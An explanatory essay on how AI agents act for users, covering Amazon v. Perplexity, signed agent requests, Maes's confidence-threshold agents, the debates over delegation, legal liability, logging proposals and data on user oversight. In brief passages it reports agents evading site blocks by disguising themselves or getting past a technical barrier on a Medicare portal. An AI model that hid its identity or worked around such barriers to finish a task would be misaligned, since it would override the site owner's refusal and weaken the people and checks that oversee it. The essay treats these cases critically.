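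Perplexity replied that Cloudflare had attributed another company's traffic to it. Cloudflare sells tools for blocking bots, so it was not a neutral tester. Perplexity also argued that fetching a page to answer a user's question was not crawling, a claim that did not depend on who was right about the traffic. It was already making a similar argument about shopping.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

In 2025 Perplexity released Comet, a web browser with an optional agent, the Assistant, that can shop on Amazon while the user is logged in to her own account. The Ninth Circuit's appeal decision in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2026) describes how it works. The Assistant takes screenshots of the page in the user's browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for the next step. The browser, running on the user's machine, then contacts Amazon.

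Browsers and crawlers identify themselves to websites with a short line of text called a user-agent string. Perplexity chose not to use this string to reveal when the Assistant was active. Amazon wanted it to, which would have let Amazon block the Assistant. The companies also dispute whether Perplexity knowingly changed the string after Amazon first identified and blocked its agent.

Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive that it would not admit Perplexity's agents, and it repeated this afterwards. In November 2025, Amazon sued Perplexity under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. For its CFAA claim, Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer without authorization, obtained information, and caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year.

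Amazon argued that Perplexity was responsible for what the Assistant did because Perplexity's servers directed it. It relied on a 2016 case that Facebook won against Power Ventures, a company that had messages sent through Facebook with its users' consent but after Facebook had told it to stop. Amazon also claimed that the Assistant created security risks and might choose a poor price or delivery option.

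Perplexity answered that its computers never contacted Amazon's. It compared the Assistant to Apple's Safari browser, which can fill in a customer's address and payment details at checkout without Apple entering the shop's computers. It also argued that Amazon's motive was to promote its own AI tools and "bombard" users with advertisements (Atkins, 2026, *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told*). The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools* quotes Perplexity as saying that agents "don't have eyeballs" to see the advertisements.

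Judge Maxine Chesney of the federal district court called it a close case in her tentative ruling but sided with Amazon, granting a preliminary injunction on 9 March 2026. According to a summary by the law firm Cooley, *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), she found that the customers' permission did not make up for the lack of Amazon's. Her order barred Perplexity's agents from Amazon's protected systems and required Perplexity to destroy the data they had obtained (eWeek, *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access*). The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, suspended the order while it considered the appeal.

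On 4 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit cancelled the injunction. The CFAA punishes "whoever" accesses a computer, meaning a person or a company, and the judges treated the Assistant as a tool that the customer used to enter Amazon's computers. They concluded that Perplexity did not enter those computers merely by receiving screenshots and sending back instructions. Because the CFAA is mainly a criminal law, the judges resolved any doubt about its meaning against liability. They also worried that Amazon's reading could make customers criminally liable merely for helping the Assistant shop.

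They considered Amazon's evidence of harm weak. According to Perplexity, Amazon's own expert had not fully reproduced the security risks, and only one of his examples involved a shopping site, which was not Amazon.

The ruling in Perplexity's favor covers only the meaning of "access" in the two hacking laws, on the facts then before the court. The judges did not decide whether Perplexity could be liable under other kinds of law, such as trespass, and they noted that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. They also left open whether different evidence could show that Perplexity controls the Assistant closely enough to be the one accessing Amazon's site.

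Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, but on 10 September the court left the ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Later that month Amazon filed an amended complaint in the district court. In it, Amazon accused Perplexity of misleading the appeals court and relied more on contract law than on hacking law, according to Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026).

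Perplexity asked Judge Chesney's court to dismiss the new complaint. At a hearing on 20 November, the judge indicated that at least one claim, about the actions of Perplexity's employees, might be viable (Eslinger, 2026, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*). By 1 December the judge had removed some claims but allowed those about the Assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*). No court has yet held a trial. The device could matter a great deal because the August ruling depended on the user's own browser contacting Amazon. If Perplexity's servers contacted Amazon instead, the company's comparison with Safari would be much weaker.

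### The owners' case and the users' case

On 20 September 2026 Amazon began blocking another agent, Meta's assistant Muse, without waiting for a court ruling. Meta had declined to remove Amazon from the service. In a notice, Amazon told Muse's users that access by an unauthorized agent broke conditions "to which our customers have agreed". Citing this agreement shifts the dispute from Meta to the customer, who has a contract with Amazon and could lose their account.

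According to Constantin, Amazon argues that a business should be able to decide whether to deal through an intermediary. Amazon compares Muse with food delivery apps and online travel agencies, which it says operate openly and respect the wishes of restaurants and airlines. It says that Muse does not identify itself, appears to store customers' login details, and shows people products without regard to their shopping history. Meta had already said that Muse stores login details securely and cannot see passwords or payment methods.

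An owner also has to pay for the servers and deal with the customer when an agent orders the wrong thing. These are good reasons to limit how fast an agent may make requests, or to require a confirmation before it pays, but weaker reasons to ban it. Losing advertising revenue is also a cost, but customers have never had to look at a shop's advertisements, and the shop can recover the money by raising its prices.

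Users can argue that a customer may already enter the shop and see her own account, so it is hard to see why she should need the shop's consent to have software click a button for her. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026), a digital rights group, supported Perplexity's appeal together with Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. The American Civil Liberties Union and the Knight First Amendment Institute also opposed Amazon's broad reading of the hacking laws (*Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity's AI Agents*). If shops could choose their customers' software, they could exclude the agents that were best at finding lower prices elsewhere. Amazon has sold its own agents since 2025, so it would be deciding which of its competitors' agents customers could use.

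The comparison with a browser has limits, though. Users can't insist that every website admit their agents, and a user who sends a thousand agents can expect objections. The users' case is also much weaker when an agent disguises itself to get past a refusal. A website that can't recognize agents can't set reasonable conditions for them, and may resort to tests that also inconvenience human visitors. Getting around a technical barrier, as OpenAI's agent did on the Medicare portal, is harder still to defend as ordinary browsing.

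Mondaq's *Ninth Circuit Vacates CFAA Injunction Against Perplexity's Comet AI Agent* suggests that, after the August ruling, site owners may need to rely on their terms of service and on technical measures. Both work better if the owner can tell which visitors are agents.

### Agents that sign their requests

A user-agent string is poor evidence of identity because any program can copy it. Owners can also check the internet address a request comes from, but these addresses change, and many customers of a cloud company may share one. In 2025 the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, set up a working group called Web Bot Auth to find something more reliable. Its approach uses digital signatures:

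1. The company that runs an agent creates two linked keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key on its website.
2. For each request, the agent's software uses the private key to sign a short statement containing the name of the site it is visiting and the times at which the signature was created and will expire. It sends the signature along with the address of the public key.
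3. The site fetches the public key and checks that it fits the signature. It rejects a signature that has expired or that names another site.

A valid signature shows that someone with the private key recently signed a request to this particular site. A stranger claiming to be the company's agent cannot produce one, and a dishonest site that receives a signature cannot reuse it at another site. OpenAI began signing its ChatGPT agent's requests this way in 2025, so a shop can admit that agent and still turn away impostors.

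A signed request, like a signed A2A agent card, doesn't show how well the agent will behave, so the website owner still has to decide which agents to admit. It also doesn't show which person sent the agent or whether that person approved the purchase, so a shop needs other records to connect an order with someone responsible for it.

Signing is also easier for some agents than for others. ChatGPT agent browses from OpenAI's computers, where the company can protect the private key. Comet runs on the user's machine, and someone else could extract a key stored there and use it. Perplexity could keep the key on its servers and sign each request from there, but that would involve its servers more closely in the visit, which might hurt its case in court.

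Incentives may be a bigger obstacle. An agent that signs its requests is easier to block, while one that imitates a person's browser may get in unnoticed. Companies therefore have little reason to sign their agents' requests unless sites offer benefits such as faster service or fewer tests. If sites offered these only to a few large companies, a small developer with an honest agent could prove its identity and still be refused.

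## How users supervise what they delegate

A website can use a signed request to identify the company that runs an agent, but the person who sent the agent needs another way to supervise it. Delegating saves her little effort if she has to approve every step, but she may discover a mistake too late if she approves none. In the early 1990s, Pattie Maes and her colleagues at the MIT Media Laboratory designed agents that asked for approval less often as they gained experience.

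Maes's *Agents that Reduce Work and Information Overload* (1994) deals with two problems, according to *Agents*, lecture notes from Brandeis University. The first is competence, or how an agent learns when and how to help, and the second is trust, or how a user can feel comfortable delegating to it. An agent that runs on rules the user writes depends on her programming skill. If an expert supplies the knowledge instead, she may not understand how the agent works or where its limits are. Maes's agents started with very little knowledge and learned mainly by watching the user, who could meanwhile learn about the agent.

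### A mail agent with two thresholds

*Learning Interface Agents* (Maes and Kozierok, 1993) describes a mail agent that stores each message and what the user did with it. It records details such as the sender, the words in the subject line and whether the user replied. When a new message arrives, the agent finds the most similar stored messages, for example the closest five. It measures similarity as a distance and gives more weight to details that have predicted the user's actions well. If she usually files messages by sender, the sender counts heavily.

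Each of the five messages then supports the action that the user took on it, with a strength of 1 divided by its distance. The agent predicts the action with the most support and calculates its confidence:

confidence = [1 − (dₚ ÷ nₚ) ÷ (dₒ ÷ nₒ)] × (nₚ + nₒ) ÷ N

*N* is the number of messages compared, here five. dₚ is the distance to the closest message with the predicted action, and nₚ is the number of messages with that action within a maximum distance. dₒ and nₒ are the same figures for messages with other actions. A negative result counts as zero. Confidence is high when the messages that support the prediction are closer and more numerous than the others, and low when few of the five are really similar.

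Suppose the user saved four of the five messages, at distances of 2, 3, 4 and 6, and deleted the fifth, at a distance of 5. Saving scores 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/6 = 1.25, and deleting scores 1/5 = 0.2, so the agent predicts she will save the new message. Its confidence is [1 − (2 ÷ 4) ÷ (5 ÷ 1)] × 5 ÷ 5 = 0.9.

The user controls the agent with two thresholds. Below the "tell-me" threshold, the agent stays silent unless she asks. Above it, the agent makes a suggestion. Above the higher "do-it" threshold, it acts without asking. If she sets them at 0.3 and 0.8, the agent treats three new messages as follows:

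| Distances of similar messages she saved | Distance of a similar message she deleted | Confidence | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 3, 4, 6 | 5 | 0.90 | Saves the message |
| 4, 7 | 5 | 0.36 | Suggests saving it |
| 4 | 5 | 0.08 | Stays silent |

In the last two rows, she also saved the rest of the five, but they are too distant to count towards the confidence.

The agent can explain a suggestion by showing the user the earlier messages it relied on. It also keeps a list of everything it did without asking, and the user can tell it not to repeat an action. Schiaffino (2006) described the two thresholds as the most common way such agents decide what to do.

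The confidence formula measures similarity, so a confidence of 0.9 doesn't mean that the agent is right 90% of the time. This matters when the user chooses a threshold. If a correct action saves her *b* seconds and a wrong one loses her *c* seconds, acting without asking is worthwhile only if the probability of being right is greater than *c* ÷ (*b* + *c*). If automatic filing saves 5 seconds and a misfiled message takes 95 seconds to find, the agent should be right more than 95% of the time. If automatic deletion also saves 5 seconds but a wrongly deleted message takes an hour to replace, the agent should be right more than 99.8% of the time. Maes and Kozierok therefore let the user set separate thresholds for each kind of action, with higher ones for actions that are hard to reverse.

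### How confidence grew

The best results from this work are for calendar agents, which used the same formula to predict how people would answer meeting invitations. Kozierok and Maes (1992), in *A Learning Interface Agent for Scheduling Meetings*, tested seven of these agents on several months of simulated invitations. They invented a research group, based mostly on real people, and decided in advance how each member would reply.

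Each agent's first five predictions were essentially guesses. Over the next few dozen, wrong predictions became much rarer, and the agents' confidence in their correct predictions began to rise while their confidence in wrong ones stayed low. A user could therefore choose a do-it threshold that let through many correct actions and few wrong ones. Kozierok and Maes published graphs but no overall success rates. They expected agents to take longer to learn about real people, who are less consistent. The mail agent had not yet been tried on real users when they described it.

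A new agent is of little use until it has seen enough examples. In *Collaborative Interface Agents*, a new user's mail agent could ask another user's more experienced agent what to do. It then made correct suggestions with high confidence as soon as the user switched it on, and that confidence was higher than it ever reached alone. But this also gave the user less time to watch the agent learn, an opportunity Maes and Kozierok had considered one of the method's main advantages.

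### Shneiderman's case for direct control

Ben Shneiderman of the University of Maryland doubted that people should delegate in this way at all. In 1982 he coined the term "direct manipulation" for pointing and clicking. He and Maes argued about agents at two conferences in 1997, and *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997) contains excerpts from these debates.

Shneiderman wanted to show people all the possibilities and let them choose. His group's FilmFinder displayed 1,500 films as dots, arranged by year and popularity. The user moved sliders to remove films that were too long or of the wrong kind, and the display changed within a tenth of a second. Once fewer than 25 films remained, their titles appeared.

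He also thought that people notice things an agent's programmer would not anticipate. A similar display showed 4,700 young offenders and how many days each had waited for a treatment plan. His team first took some strange lines in the display for a bug, but the lines represented young people from one county who had been brought in on the same day on the same drug charge.

Shneiderman's main concern was responsibility. He argued that users who see the alternatives and make the choice can answer for it, whereas talk of intelligent agents encourages people to blame the computer. He gave an example from the second debate, where a colleague borrowed his autofocus camera. Almost all the pictures came out blurred, because the colleague didn't know that the camera focused on whatever was in the centre, which was a poster behind the speakers. Shneiderman blamed himself for giving no instructions,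 but also the colleague and perhaps the manufacturer.

Maes replied that agents and direct interfaces complement each other, and that an agent needs a good direct interface beside it so that users can bypass the agent when they want to. But she thought Shneiderman's examples involved trained users and well-organized data, while the web was unstructured, changed constantly and attracted people with no training. Nobody could put all of it on a screen. She added that there is some work people don't want to do, and that even a perfect interface for repairing her car's engine would not make her repair it.

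Maes also denied that delegating means giving up all control. In Kasbah, the MIT marketplace, a user could tell an agent to sell a CD for $12, to go no lower than $9, and to wait until near the end of two months before cutting the price. The agent handled the negotiation, but the user still set the lowest price. Maes limited her case to tasks where mistakes do little harm, such as suggesting a web page that turns out to be dull, and agreed that people should take responsibility for their agents.

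By the end of the debate, the two agreed on a good deal. Shneiderman accepted that a program could adapt without showing it, as long as what the user saw stayed predictable, and Maes accepted that users must be able to understand and control their agents. Horvitz (1999) developed principles for combining agents with direct manipulation, and warned against using complicated reasoning to make up for a bad interface. Neither side presented a test in which people did the same task with an agent and by direct manipulation, although Shneiderman repeatedly called for such studies.

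For information gathering, Maes was right that an overview of the whole web is impossible. FilmFinder worked because somebody had already collected the films. But her argument that an agent's mistakes do little harm assumes that the user notices them. A user would notice if the agent recommended a dull page, but not if it left out a flight.

### Lanier's objection

Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality, rejected agents altogether. In *Agents of Alienation*, he argues that people make themselves less intelligent to suit the program. People who believe an agent is clever defer to it, begin to think of it as a person, and then limit themselves to the categories it can handle. He saw this in owners of the Newton, Apple's handheld computer, who awkwardly adapted their behaviour to take simple notes and favoured tasks that fitted its database.

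He also expected agents to narrow what people read. An agent might infer that a user who reads about Balinese ritual likes travel, and offer her a game show about travel. If she watches it because nothing else is available, the agent counts that as evidence that its inference was right.

If Lanier is right, an agent's growing success could mean either that it has learned the user's habits or that the user has adopted habits it can predict. This ambiguity does not affect the results for the calendar agents, because the simulated people's replies were fixed in advance, but it would affect a study of real users. However, Lanier relied on his own observations and did not compare people who used agents with similar people who did not.

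He accepted that his objection would disappear if users could see and edit what the agent believed about them, though he thought the program would then no longer be an agent. Maes wanted users to have access to the agent's model of them, so the two disagreed more about what to call such a program than about how to design it.

Maes also answered the complaint that agents make people ignorant. She agreed that she would never learn about engines if a mechanic always repaired her car, but she preferred to learn about other things. The comparison is imperfect because a driver can tell whether the engine starts, while someone who receives a list of flights has no equally simple way to tell whether it is complete.

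### What approval cannot reveal

Suppose three airlines fly from Seattle to Boston, but the traveller's agent knows of only two. It asks her permission to open the first airline's website, search for fares, open the second airline's website and search again. All four requests are reasonable, so she approves them. The third airline has the cheapest fare, but none of the requests gives her any reason to think of it, so she misses that fare even though she checked everything the agent did.

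Asking the user for approval is much more useful for an action that could do harm, such as paying for a ticket, because she sees the airline, date and price just before she commits. Built-in limits on payments or deletion also help prevent harmful actions, but she cannot tell from either method whether the search was thorough. Citations do not help much with this either, since even an accurate citation supports only what the agent included.

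Learning from feedback has the same weakness. The mail agent learns of a mistake when the user does something other than what it suggested. But if an agent wrongly leaves out an article, the user doesn't see the article and cannot object, so the agent may go on leaving out similar ones.

A user can get some evidence about omissions in other ways. The agent can report which sources it searched, which it could not open and why it stopped. The user can also check whether the list contains items she knows should be there. A more elaborate check is to compare two separate searches, much as biologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching animals twice. Suppose one search finds 20 suitable hotels, another finds 15, and 12 appear in both. The second search found 12 of the first search's 20, or 60%. If it also found 60% of all suitable hotels, there are 15 ÷ 0.6 = 25 in total. The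 two lists together contain 23, so about two are missing.

This estimate assumes that the searches are independent. Two agents that use the same search engine will probably miss many of the same hotels, so the estimate will be too low and the combined list will look more complete than it is.

### Who answers for an agent's acts

In 1995 remarks collected by Elon University, Maes expected disputes about responsibility, for example when an agent buys something its owner doesn't want. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (1999), a model law that nearly every US state has since adopted, provided a legal answer.

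The act defines an electronic agent as a program or other automated means that someone uses to start an action, or respond to electronic records or performances, without a person reviewing it. Under section 14, two electronic agents can form a contract even if nobody knew what the programs were doing or read the terms. An electronic agent and a person can also form one. The official comments treat the program as a tool and generally hold whoever uses it responsible for the results. So if the traveller's agent buys a ticket for Thursday instead of Friday, she cannot escape the contract merely by showing that she never saw the order.

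Section 10 gives people some protection when they make a mistake in dealing with someone else's program. If a traveller types 2 tickets instead of 1 and the airline's program gives her no chance to correct the error, she can cancel, as long as she reports it promptly, returns what she received and hasn't benefited from it. The section does not clearly cover a mistake by her own program, for which she would have to rely on the general law of contract.

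The act also doesn't settle whether the user or the company that built her agent should bear the loss. That depends on their agreement and on other law, such as consumer protection. The drafters were thinking of programs that followed preset instructions, but they foresaw that programs might one day learn and act autonomously, and they left courts room to adapt. The appeals court in Amazon's case against Perplexity also treated the agent as the customer's tool, but did not decide who pays for a bad purchase.

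### Identifiers and activity logs

A rule about responsibility helps an injured person only if they can find out whose agent harmed them. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan et al., 2024) proposes giving an identifier to each instance of a system, such as a single session. Someone dealing with that instance could look up information about it, such as its safety certifications, and an investigator could find out whom to contact after an incident. This goes further than a signed request, which identifies only the company.

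*Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), by Chan, Ezell and colleagues, combines identifiers with real-time monitoring and activity logs. Monitoring can stop some harmful actions as they happen, and logs let people reconstruct them later. For the traveller, a log could show that the agent never contacted the third airline, provided she or an auditor knew the airline existed. It could also show whether the agent had chosen Thursday on its own or followed her instructions.

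Logs reduce privacy, since a full record of a search reveals the traveller's plans and perhaps what she was willing to pay. They also give more power to whoever keeps them. When users run agents on their own computers, there is no intermediary company to keep the log. Chan and colleagues discuss these problems and suggest that companies supplying computing power or online tools could do some of the logging. The proposals describe what such a system could record, but they do not test whether users would read the records or catch more mistakes.

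### How much people supervise now

The best figures on how people supervise agents come from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. By default, it asks for approval before each action, but users can let it proceed without asking. In February 2026, Anthropic published a study of how people use it, which The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reproduces.

The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among people who had used it for about 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from approving each step to watching the agent and intervening when something looked wrong.

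Anthropic interprets the steady rise as users gradually coming to trust the agent, much as Maes had hoped. It adds that some users may have changed the settings just because they preferred greater independence. The experienced group also excludes anyone who tried the agent and gave up, so its members may have been more trusting from the start. The figures do not show how many mistakes either group caught.

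The work people delegate is also becoming more valuable. Anthropic analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. Using prices in advertisements for freelance work, it estimated that the value of a typical task rose by about 25% over that period.

These results may not apply to agents that gather information, because a programmer who skips the approvals can still run the finished program and see whether it works. Both studies also come from the company that sells the agent, which has an interest in showing that users trust it.

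Users often have little information when deciding how much to delegate to an agent. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 prominent agents, using public information and correspondence with their developers. It found no published results from the developer's own safety tests for 25 of them, and no information about testing by outsiders for 23. For many agents sold to businesses, it was unclear whether customers could inspect a record of the agent's individual steps.

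A developer may have run tests or kept logs without reporting them, so these figures measure disclosure, not safety. But a user can choose a sensible threshold only if she knows how often the agent has been right on similar tasks. Kozierok and Maes planned to give each user a graph of her own agent's correct and incorrect predictions for this purpose. An information agent would also need to show how often it misses relevant information, which its developer could measure on searches with known answers.
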